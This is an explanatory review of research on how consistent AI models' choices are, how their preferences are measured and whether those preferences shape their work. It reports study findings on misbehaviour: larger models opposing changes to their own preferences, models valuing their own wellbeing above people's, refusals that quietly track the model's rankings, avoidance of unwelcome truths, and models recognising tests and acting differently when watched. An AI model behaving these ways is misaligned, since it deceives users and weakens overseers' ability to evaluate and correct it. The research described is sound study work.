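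Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding was that models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were clearly more incoherent. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run, though the researchers picked this as an extreme example.

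If this pattern holds, seeing an agent fail once at a long task doesn't help much in predicting how it will fail next time. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the plant melt down.

Averaging many answers made the results more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size. Averaging is less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because it can't average actions such as sending an email.

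### What the study leaves open

The evidence about model size is less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Making the networks larger improved their aim faster than it improved their reliability in reaching that point. In an earlier survey of 15 people, the animals, people, organisations and AI models that some participants judged more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by others. The survey was small, recorded only opinions and compared very different things.

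*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that coherence stayed the same or improved as models grew in most of the experiments. It also objects that a model that almost never errs can still score close to 1 on the paper's measure of incoherence. The software example supports this second objection. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model whose pass rate rises from 10% to 90% is scored as much more incoherent even though it fails far less often.

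This arithmetic does not explain the finding about long tasks. The models made more errors on those tasks, which would lower the measure for a single test. Across many tests, the measure rises when more of the failures come from tests that the model passes in other runs, and an observer would struggle to foresee those failures. The comparison within each question is less reliable, because some wrong answers may take more reasoning to reach. Long attempts would then contain a wider variety of wrong answers whichever model was answering.

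In replies to the post, members of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of their writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure that have different causes and remedies.

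The LessWrong post also accuses the researchers of assuming that agents won't hide their aims. One of the researchers replied that an agent hiding its aims would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended, and so would show up as bias. That is true if someone measures the agent while it is acting on those aims. But a multiple-choice science question would give it little reason to act on them, so its answers might not reveal them.

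The study also provides little evidence about values that come from badly chosen rewards. Hägele and colleagues believe that, for their tasks, training rewarded something close to what the developers wanted. They worry that where the two differ, bias would come to dominate as models improve. A model whose training rewarded cheating could then cheat very reliably.

### Mistakes that repeat

Some newer models often repeat their mistakes. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3, on following paths in images and reporting sequences of eight colours. Each model was tested three times on each of 300 images. When a model got the same image wrong in two runs, it gave the same wrong sequence 41.7% to 74.3% of the time, depending on the model. Random errors would rarely match, because there are so many possible sequences. Someone who had seen a model's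 mistake on one of these images could therefore often predict its next attempt.

An artificial agent's moral choices can differ from people's and still be consistent. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how people and language models choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The models weighted the patients' attributes differently than people did. Human answers varied, but a model tended to give the same answer each time. If people split 60 to 40 on a case, the best forecast of a stranger's answer is right 60% of the time. If a model answers consistently, seeing its answer once is enough to predict its next answer about the same two patients, though not about two different ones.

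Some agents behave much more consistently than others. Across 8,000 runs, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions, while Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2. Consistent behaviour was correlated with correct answers, partly because easy tasks produce both. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that making an agent more capable does not automatically make it more reliable. It also examines whether an agent can recognise when it is likely to fail. An inconsistent agent that could do this would at least be able to flag which of its answers to distrust.

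### How well people foresee what a model will do

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what people infer from seeing a model answer one question. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered another question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

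People's inferences were regular enough for a small language model to learn them. Vafa and colleagues used that model to estimate what people would expect of eight larger models, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the estimates matched the larger models' actual performance. Of the eight, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. It scored lowest, at 0.379, for users who needed to be 99% confident, though Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored only slightly higher, at 0.392. The score for these more cautious users depends almost entirely on how much confidence people have in answers that turn out to be wrong.

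A strange pattern of abilities can mislead people. Llama-2 70B correctly worked out a football player's position after some swaps, then failed on an almost identical question. Vafa and colleagues also imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. A user who sees it solve the harder problems will trust it with the easier ones. The user might be better off with a model that can do only arithmetic, because they would soon learn not to ask it calculus questions.

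In an earlier experiment, reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent's abilities to rise and fall together even after seeing evidence that they did not, and never formed a complete picture of its strengths and weaknesses.

A model's explanations of its own answers can help people predict how it will answer related questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) showed people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. For example, the first question might ask whether all birds fly, and the second whether some birds do. People predicted more accurately after they saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, though some of the improvement may have come from considering the question a second time.

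Hong and Roth also asked two language models to make the predictions. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model gained less mainly because it already predicted better without explanations. An assessor might therefore use one language model to help predict another, much as people use their own minds to predict other people.

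These experiments tested people who had seen very little of the model they were predicting, and most concerned whether it would answer correctly, not what it valued. They are good evidence that first impressions mislead, but they do not show how well an assessor could predict a model after studying thousands of its recorded choices.

### Why people want decisions they can foresee

Judges in many legal systems follow past decisions wherever they can, a principle called stare decisis, so that people can plan. Two firms, for example, can sign a contract because they know how a court would enforce it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that an engineer might find the principle baffling, since it ties the future to the past when methods keep improving, but they argue that algorithms that take over social functions should be similarly predictable to the people they govern.

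By this standard, Agent B is better than Agent A. Customers who know B's rule can buy a heavy lamp elsewhere if they might need to return it. A customer of Agent A who deserves a refund has a one in five chance of being refused and can't find out beforehand whether that will happen. But B's rule is still unfair, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want other qualities besides predictability, such as transparency and having someone take responsibility when things go wrong.

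They also expect that the specific behaviour of a general AI may be unpredictable even if its programmers do everything right. That is acceptable in a chess program because spectators do not need to plan around its next move. Loan applicants do need to foresee individual decisions, so a bank may have good reason to choose a simpler agent that follows published rules over a more capable one that does not.

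### When divergence makes prediction harder

Unfamiliar values make an agent's choices harder to predict, especially for someone who has little experience with the agent and relies on her own sense of what is reasonable. Carlsmith doubts that today's training produces very strange drives, but accepts that alien motives are harder to predict. A long record of the agent's choices removes much of this difficulty if the agent behaves consistently and new cases resemble old ones. If the agent is erratic, the record mainly helps to estimate how often it behaves erratically, and this would be equally true if its values were fully human.

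Human-like values help prediction most in situations that nobody has recorded. A person can imagine such a situation and have some idea what another person would do in it, but a strange agent's past choices may fit several rules that give different predictions for that situation. This advantage holds only if the agent remains human-like in new situations. If it resembles people only in familiar ones, an observer who has learned to trust her instincts about it will make confident but wrong predictions elsewhere.

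The refund shop could prepare for this by looking for rules that have always given the same result and testing a case where their results would differ. It could order a light item by courier, ask for a refund, and submit the same claim several times to see whether the answer changes. Before each answer, staff could also write down their own prediction and one based on the record. If the predictions based on the record keep proving more accurate, staff should stop relying on their instincts about that agent.

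## Measuring an agent's preferences with forced choices

The refund shop's staff learned about their agents mostly from whatever claims customers made. An assessor who can question an agent directly can choose the cases herself. In a forced-choice test, she asks the agent to pick one option from each of many pairs, then works out a ranking that would explain its choices. Suppose a town library wants an agent to help spend its budget, and the assessor has to find out which outcomes the agent prefers.

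### From a list of outcomes to a ranking

She starts by writing the outcomes, each a short sentence such as "The library repairs its roof" or "The library opens on Sundays". They should be similar in length and tone, or she may measure the agent's preference for certain wording instead. She then pairs them. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, but 500 make 124,750, so with a long list she can ask about only some of the pairs. The most useful pairs are usually those she has asked little about and whose outcomes seem close in value.

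Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so she asks about each pair several times. She also swaps the options half the time, in case the agent favours whichever comes first. If it picks the roof in all five trials that list the roof first and in two of the five that list it second, she estimates that it prefers the roof 70% of the time.

Next, the researcher fits a ranking to the agent's choices on most of the pairs and uses it to predict the agent's choices on the rest. Without this check, a good fit might only show that the ranking had enough adjustable numbers to match the choices she fitted it to. Finally, she asks people to choose between the same pairs, because the agent's ranking alone can't show how far it differs from them.

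### The Thurstonian model

The usual way to fit the ranking goes back to work that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. His model gives each outcome a mean value, μ, and a variance, σ², which describes how much that value varies from one occasion to the next. At each comparison, the agent behaves as if it drew a value for each outcome from a bell curve and picked the higher one. The chance that it prefers x to y is then

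P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose the roof has a mean of 1.0, Sunday opening has a mean of 0.2, and both have a variance of 1. The difference between the means is 0.8, and dividing it by √2 gives 0.57. About 71% of a bell curve lies below that point, so the agent should choose the roof 71% of the time. If both variances were 0.1, the same means would give 96%.

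If new sofas are added as a third option, with a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 1, the agent should choose Sunday opening over the sofas 69% of the time and the roof over the sofas 86% of the time. An assessor who knew only how often the agent chose the roof over Sunday opening, and Sunday opening over the sofas, could assume equal variances, predict how often it would choose the roof over the sofas, and test that prediction. If the agent chose the sofas over the roof most of the time, its preferences would form a cycle, and no set of means could reproduce all three majorities.

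The predictions depend only on the differences between the means, relative to the spread. Adding 5 to every mean changes no prediction. The assessor therefore can't meaningfully compare an agent's 1.0 for the roof with a person's 1.0, but can compare their rankings or how often each would choose the roof.

### The evidence for coherent values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method to 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked the models which of two they would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the two outcomes. The models included many smaller ones as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed.

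The choices became more coherent as the models became larger and more capable. Coin flips would produce a cycle in 25% of groups of three outcomes, while the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Thurstonian rankings also predicted the larger models' choices more accurately on pairs not used to fit them. Mazeika and colleagues could estimate the fitted values from activity inside the networks, again more accurately in larger models. They conclude that value systems emerge in language models as the models grow. The larger models' rankings also resembled one another, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training text.

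Some of the preferences were ones that no developer would have wanted. To see how GPT-4o traded lives in one country against lives in another, the researchers asked about different numbers of lives and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here U is the fitted value of saving N lives, and a and b are numbers the researchers estimated. The curves implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed than smaller ones to later changes to their own preferences.

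A mild preference can produce an exchange rate of ten to one. Suppose that saving ten times as many lives raises an outcome's value by 0.8, and that saving one Japanese life is worth 0.8 more than saving one American life. Saving ten American lives is then worth the same as saving one Japanese life. But if each outcome's value has a variance of 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 71% of the time. The ratio is large because the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices, which is a serious fault but a different one from placing little value on American lives.

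Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the rankings stayed similar under changes that should not matter. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. GPT-4o's rankings under these versions correlated strongly with one another. But if a test always requires a choice, changing the language or the labels won't reveal that an agent has no preference.

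### Allowing a neutral answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives using GPT-4o and two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which required leaning towards one country or the other, GPT-4o favoured some of the 11 countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair.

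GPT-4o may value the lives equally and give its forced answers only to break ties. Or training may have taught it to say that all lives are equal, while its forced answers reveal a leaning it would otherwise not express. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, always favouring the same country could affect where an agent sends the only ambulance. To find out whether a model acts on such answers, researchers have to attach consequences to them, as in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), where a model must carry out whichever task it picks.

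Models often give neutral answers when a test allows them. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to choose between abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal" or "depends". The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. The models could still have values, because "depends" is a sensible answer to whether privacy matters more than truthfulness, and most people would probably want to know more about the case.

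Dropping neutral answers raised the correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's ranking of abstract values and its forced choices in concrete dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when Mahajan and colleagues also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained to rank the values. An assessor therefore does best to ask about each pair with and without a neutral option, and to report the share of neutral answers beside the forced ranking.

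Khan and colleagues also found that small changes in format shifted the answers of five leading models. They took 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, reversed the order of the answer scale, and had the models reply with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries' answers. In a separate hiring task, the models judged some cover letters differently when asked to give reasons before a rating.

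This need not contradict the robustness checks in *Utility Engineering*, because the two studies measured different things. As with the peer-review scores, ratings can shift while the ranking hardly changes. Averaging over both orders also removes some of the effects that Khan and colleagues set out to measure. A ranking may therefore be stable enough to use even when a single survey answer is not.

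### Picking the same letter every time

Averaging over both orders can make a bias toward one position look like indifference. An agent that always answers "A" picks the roof every time the roof comes first and never when it comes second. Its average is 50%, the same as that of an agent that weighed the options and found them equal.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models pick the same letter in both orders because they are indifferent between the options. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked "A" whichever option was listed first. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and always took the car when it was $1,000. Treating a repeated letter as a 50–50 preference also made the fitted rankings more accurate for many models.

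*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offers some support from choices between investments. Position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons where one investment was plainly better. It decided 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with a higher risk, and 42% where the investments were designed to be equally attractive.

But indifference can't be the whole explanation. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas in which two values conflict, and collected 40 answers to each. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to reply with a bare letter and had little room to reason, it mostly gave the same letter whichever order the options were in, on all 18 dilemmas. With reasoning switched on, it did so on only 22% of them, and most of its choices followed the content of the options. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 61% in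 a subscription tool that asked for a bare letter to 22% in a setup that allowed reasoning.

Judged only by its averages from the first setup, DeepSeek would have seemed neutral on every dilemma. Won and colleagues argue that an assessor cannot interpret a result near 50% without checking how often the letter stayed the same when the options were swapped. Some repetition is normal, since they estimate that a truly indifferent model would show the same majority letter in both orders on about a third of the dilemmas. They do not claim that the answers DeepSeek gave after reasoning are its true values, because reasoning might create a preference as well as uncover one.

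The order of the options can also affect estimates built from the choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used choices between alternatives to estimate what models would pay for certain features. Order bias remained in every model for which these estimates were possible.

### Improving an outcome one step at a time

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that ranking a fixed list shows little about whether an agent's values extend to new cases. If an agent would rather have the roof repaired than open on Sundays, it should normally still choose the roof when the repair is better. The researchers took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making seven-step ladders. People flagged 35 ladders for revision, and the researchers kept the 100 ladders that passed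 three checks by another model, GPT-5.5.

The study tested 16 model configurations, some of them the same model with reasoning on and off. Each configuration compared every version of an outcome with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, in both orders. This gave 3,000 curves per configuration, each showing how often the seven versions of one outcome were chosen over the same alternative. A curve passed if this rate never fell as the outcome improved, so even a single dip from 0.50 to 0.48 would make it fail.

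On average, 59.5% of curves passed, and the best configuration, Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1%. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, but their choices between those steps and other outcomes often did not match this ordering.

| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off → on | Curves with a clear trend, reasoning off → on |
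|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

Letting the models reason raised the pass rate for five of these six models and lowered it for GLM-4.5. Size mattered less, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both settings, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, passed 60.0% of its curves without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may make the small models more coherent, but they did not test this.

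The benefit of reasoning is harder to judge from the pass rate because a flat curve never falls and therefore passes. If an agent answered "A" every time, each step would win half its comparisons and the agent would score 100%. Flat curves can also be reasonable, since someone who would always choose a cure for cancer over a library roof will do so however good the roof is. In all six models, reasoning reduced the share of curves that showed a statistically clear trend. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models favoring one side of the comparison at every step rather than ordering the steps better.

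### Why the studies disagree

Both sets of results could be true of the same agent. A curve has six chances to fall, one between each step and the next. If the chance of a fall were 8% each time, independently, about 60% of curves would pass, close to the average that Ajayi and colleagues found. Such an agent usually moves in the right direction, so a fitted ranking would predict most of its choices. Knowing the step did help to predict choices on held-back comparisons for about 95% of ladders.

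*Utility Engineering* mainly tested whether a ranking could predict which option the agent would choose in each pair, while the ladders tested whether each in a series of small improvements made an outcome more attractive to the agent. The first test is more relevant if the library's agent only has to choose between a roof and some sofas. But if it has to compare seven quotes for the same roof against other uses of the money, small reversals in its preferences could waste a lot of that money.

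The choice of outcomes also affects how coherent an agent looks. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) wrote 144 teaching scenarios for GPT-5.1 to choose between. For each of 48 principles, one scenario followed the principle, one was neutral and one went against it. Autenrieth asked about all 10,296 pairs ten times each, and 99.78% of sampled groups of three scenarios were free of cycles.

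That is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose an agent always prefers following a principle to being neutral, and being neutral to going against one, but settles every other pair with a single coin flip. Cycles could arise only among three scenarios of the same type, so 97.3% of all groups of three would still be free of them. Similarly, an assessor who mostly lists obviously good and obviously bad outcomes will find almost any competent agent coherent, so the difficult pairs need a separate score.

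Studies also differ in how the agent answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked for a single letter, and the later experiments show that letting an agent reason first can change both its choices and their consistency. If the library's agent will reason before it spends money, the assessor should let it reason in the test. The effect of scale also depends on which models are compared. *Utility Engineering* covered a wide range of models, including very weak ones, whereas the clearest evidence against an effect of scale comes from three models in one family. Coherence could rise steeply from weak models to decent ones and then level off.

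### A very large study with a weak design

Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models, but the large sample doesn't correct a flaw in the method. Each model had to invent a dilemma between two values, such as security and concern for all people, and then choose. Two models therefore never answered the same question, and a model that favours security might invent more dangerous situations. The scenario texts are not public, so nobody else can check whether this happened.

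Some of the reported consistency is also guaranteed. Lee treats agreement among at least three of every five related choices as evidence of genuine preferences, but any five choices between two options must include three that agree. Lee also reports a further check after three to four weeks, but the paper is dated April 2026 and lists April 9 and 10 as the access dates for two of the models, which leaves too little time for that check.

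The study is therefore poor evidence about which values the models rank first. Its results on consistency are more useful. The models made the same choice 91.7% to 98.6% of the time when the same prompt was repeated, but they made the same choice in all five versions of a dilemma in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases. If those figures are right, a new story changes the answer more often than random variation between runs does. Five matching answers is a strict test, though, because an agent that made its usual choice in nine stories out of ten would pass it only 59% of the time.

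### Refusals and the missing human answers

An agent may also refuse to choose. Suppose the assessor asks 100 times whether the library should cut its children's books or its large-print books, and the agent refuses 60 times, chooses to cut children's books 30 times and chooses to cut large-print books 10 times. If she discards the refusals, she will report a 75% preference for cutting children's books, although the agent usually left the decision to someone else, which may be what the library wants. Won and colleagues reduced such refusals by writing dilemmas in which the decision clearly belonged to the agent, but a test built this way can't measure how readily the agent would hand a decision back.

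The step researchers most often omit is asking people to choose between the same pairs. Mazeika and colleagues compared models with politicians, and later with a citizens' assembly, but they used language models to simulate the humans. Their results therefore cannot show how far GPT-4o's valuation of lives differs from the choices people would make if they were also forced to choose. People might also value lives in some countries more than in others, though perhaps not in the same countries.

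Autenrieth consulted 23 experts on education and related fields, but they rated the importance of the principles and did not choose between the scenarios. The experts disagreed most about emotional matters. In a later round with 17 of them, one preferred an AI that gives emotional support directly, eight preferred one that recognises stress and refers the learner to a human, and the other eight thought both had a place. GPT-5.1 favoured emotional responsiveness. This suggests that the model and the experts differ on emotional support, but the results don't show by how much, because they answered different questions.

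A direct comparison between people and an agent needs the same pairs, the same wording and the same option to answer "no preference". It also needs some repeated questions for each person, to show how consistent individuals are. An agent that chooses the roof in 71 out of 100 trials is inconsistent, whereas if 71 out of 100 people choose it, every one of them may be certain.

With such data, the assessor can calculate the agent's excess disagreement, which is how much more often it disagrees with people than they disagree with one another. Suppose 71% of people choose the roof, the rest choose Sunday opening, and all of them stick to their choice. Two people picked at random will disagree about 41% of the time (2 × 0.71 × 0.29). An agent that always chooses the roof will disagree with a random person 29% of the time, and one that always chooses Sunday opening will disagree 71% of the time.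 The two agents are equally decisive and would look equally coherent, but only the second has positive excess disagreement.

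## Checking whether measured preferences govern conduct

Suppose the library's agent chooses the roof over Sunday opening in 71 of 100 trials, and a ranking fitted to its choices predicts new choices well. The assessor still doesn't know whether that ranking affects how the agent does its work. A man may sincerely rank the corner shop above the supermarket and still buy all his food at the supermarket, because shopping at the corner shop costs him money and praising it doesn't. An agent's answers and its work may also come from different parts of its training. It may have learned from human text which of two outcomes sounds better, and from rewards how to write a good letter. What it learned from the text need not affect the letter.

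### From a ranking to a prediction

The assessor can start by writing down a result she would expect only if the ranking guides the agent's work. For example, she could ask the agent to write a short history of the library for a competition, telling it that the prize money will repair the roof, then set the same task again, saying that the money will pay for Sunday opening. If the agent prefers the roof repair and acts on that preference, the history it writes for the roof should usually be better.

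If the two histories are equally good, she can look for the reason by asking for two more, one with no prize and one with an instruction to try as hard as possible. If that instruction makes no difference, the comparison between the prizes shows nothing, because either the agent was already doing its best or the judges can't tell good histories from bad ones.

An agent's choices also depend on what it believes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then work out which costs would make its decisions sensible. Suppose the library's agent closes the reading room whenever it puts the chance of a leak above 20%. At exactly 20%, the expected costs of staying open and closing must be equal:

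0.2 × cost of a leak on readers = 0.8 × cost of closing for nothing

The agent treats a leak as four times as bad as a needless closure. If it rates the two as equally bad in a forced-choice test, its ranking does not match its conduct. An assessor who looked only at how often the room closed might attribute the closures to caution when a forecast of bad weather caused them.

### Offering models outcomes they prefer

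In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a competition of this kind with seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first had each model choose between outcomes of four kinds: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting different policies. Rankings fitted to some of these choices predicted 94.4% of the rest on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome.

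Each model then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on what went wrong in an incident, and translations from Chinese into English. Each model was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version, this outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. This produced 8,400 pairs of entries, which three language models compared without seeing the promise of funding.

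The table shows how often the judges preferred the entry written under the first-named condition, excluding ties. If the condition made no difference, the figure would be about 50%.

| Conditions compared | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard or no such instruction | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
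| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

Promising a preferred outcome had no clear effect for any model on any task. Telling the models to try hard clearly improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so they were able to do better and the judges were able to detect it. That instruction made essays about 17 words longer on average, while promising a preferred outcome made them 0.3 words longer. Neither letting the models reason before they wrote essays nor widening the gap between the two outcomes in the model's ranking made a difference. A promise to save 1,000 people produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake.

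Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices in a forced-choice test are not evidence that the measured preferences motivate it in other settings. They add that a preference that looks misaligned is therefore not necessarily a safety concern.

The evidence for the first conclusion is good, at least for these models and tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the overall result is 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect is probably small. Models might have suspected that the sponsor didn't exist, but harmful outcomes presented in much the same way still lowered the quality of the work. That doesn't rule out disbelief, because a harmful cause might trigger a trained aversion whether or not the model believed the story.

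The safety conclusion needs more care. Many of the low-ranked outcomes were still good, and someone who prefers one charity to another may work equally hard for both. We expect a professional translator to translate just as well for a client she dislikes. Zhou and Ackerman did not test people, so their results can't show that preferences affect models' conduct less than people's. A preference between nationalities could also decide where an agent sends the only ambulance, even if it never affects how well the agent writes.

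### Advice, refusals and the choice of work

Preferences have a much clearer effect when a model makes recommendations. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested five unnamed leading models. Each model chose between 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time, and separately ranked 36 of them in a single list. For every model, the ranking implied by its paired choices had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 with its list, where 1 means exactly the same order.

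The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, which of two recipients a user should donate to. Each model's advice followed its own preferences almost perfectly, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. That isn't very surprising, because the question was so similar to the one used to measure preferences. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to follow their own preferences. Advice on how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients is a better test, and the correlations were still between 0.80 and 0.91.

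The models also refused to give advice more often when they ranked the recipient low. Three of them gave different reasons for refusing, depending on the recipient's rank. Their refusals described the donation as a personal decision 96% to 99% of the time when the recipient was in the most preferred quarter, compared with 51% to 61% in the least preferred quarter. A user who got one of these refusals could not know that it depended partly on the model's ranking.

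Preferences had little effect on how well the models performed. Slama and colleagues had them answer 9,427 reading questions and told them that correct answers would raise money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. One of the two that did better answered 88.9% of the questions correctly for its least preferred recipient and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 answers. On longer tasks that needed tools, the researchers found no significant effect, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one. They did not directly measure sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

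In *AI Revealed Preferences*, 20 models chose between pairs of tasks and had to carry out the ones they picked. One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work that needed a similar amount of text, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

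In another experiment, the models chose between questions, and the researchers fitted a rating to each feature of a question. They used the Elo scale from chess, where the probability of choosing an option rated d points higher is

P = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

Questions whose honest answer would probably be unwelcome to the asker scored 310 points lower than otherwise similar questions, so a model would choose one over a similar question only about 14% of the time. Nearly every model's favourite questions were ones the researchers had written to see what models write when they can choose any topic. The 20 models wrote 400 essays on topics of their own choice, and another model labelled 84% of them contemplative.

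The study's term for avoiding unwelcome truths, "covert sycophancy", goes a little beyond the experiment, because the models could always answer a different question instead. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her novel is any good gives it no other question to answer. The finding matters more for an agent that works through a queue of requests and can leave the awkward ones until last.

These experiments are consistent with each other if a model's preferences affect what it picks or recommends much more than how well it does a task. Slama and colleagues suggest two reasons this may happen. Training to be helpful may suppress the preferences during a task, or the preferences may be shallow associations with little effect on anything else. If training does suppress them, they could reappear where being helpful doesn't settle what to do, for example when two users need the same agent at once.

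*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* gives some reason to think that measured preferences are more than a summary of a model's answers. In two models, it identified a pattern of internal activity that tracks which tasks the model will choose, even as different prompts change its preferences. According to MATS, a research training programme, the pattern found in the helpful assistant can also steer the choices of an evil character with largely opposite preferences. The pattern therefore seems to help produce the choices, but this evidence does not show whether the preferences affect how hard a model works on a task.

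Preferences measured through questions may also fail to predict behavior in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the final round of several games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself ended up with. The size of the errors about a partner's money or environmental damage varied by game and model. Assessors who want to predict how an agent will bargain should therefore test it in bargaining tasks.

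### When a model can tell that it is being tested

All these experiments assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, threatens this assumption. A model might behave better because it expects someone to judge it, or worse because it believes a simulation has no real consequences.

Suppose an agent takes unsafe shortcuts in 10% of its real jobs, but recognises 90% of tests and never takes shortcuts in those. The assessor will see shortcuts in only 1% of tests (0.1 × 10%), and running ten thousand tests will only make her estimate of that 1% more precise. If she knew that the agent recognised 90% of tests, she could divide 1% by 0.1 to get the true rate. But she would also have to know how it behaves in the tests it recognises, and she can't trust the results of those tests.

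In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which were tests. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

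Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the measurement in September 2026 with 12 models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested scored highest, with Google's models rising from 0.76 to 0.87. Even the best model would misjudge some transcripts, and all three companies have since released newer models.

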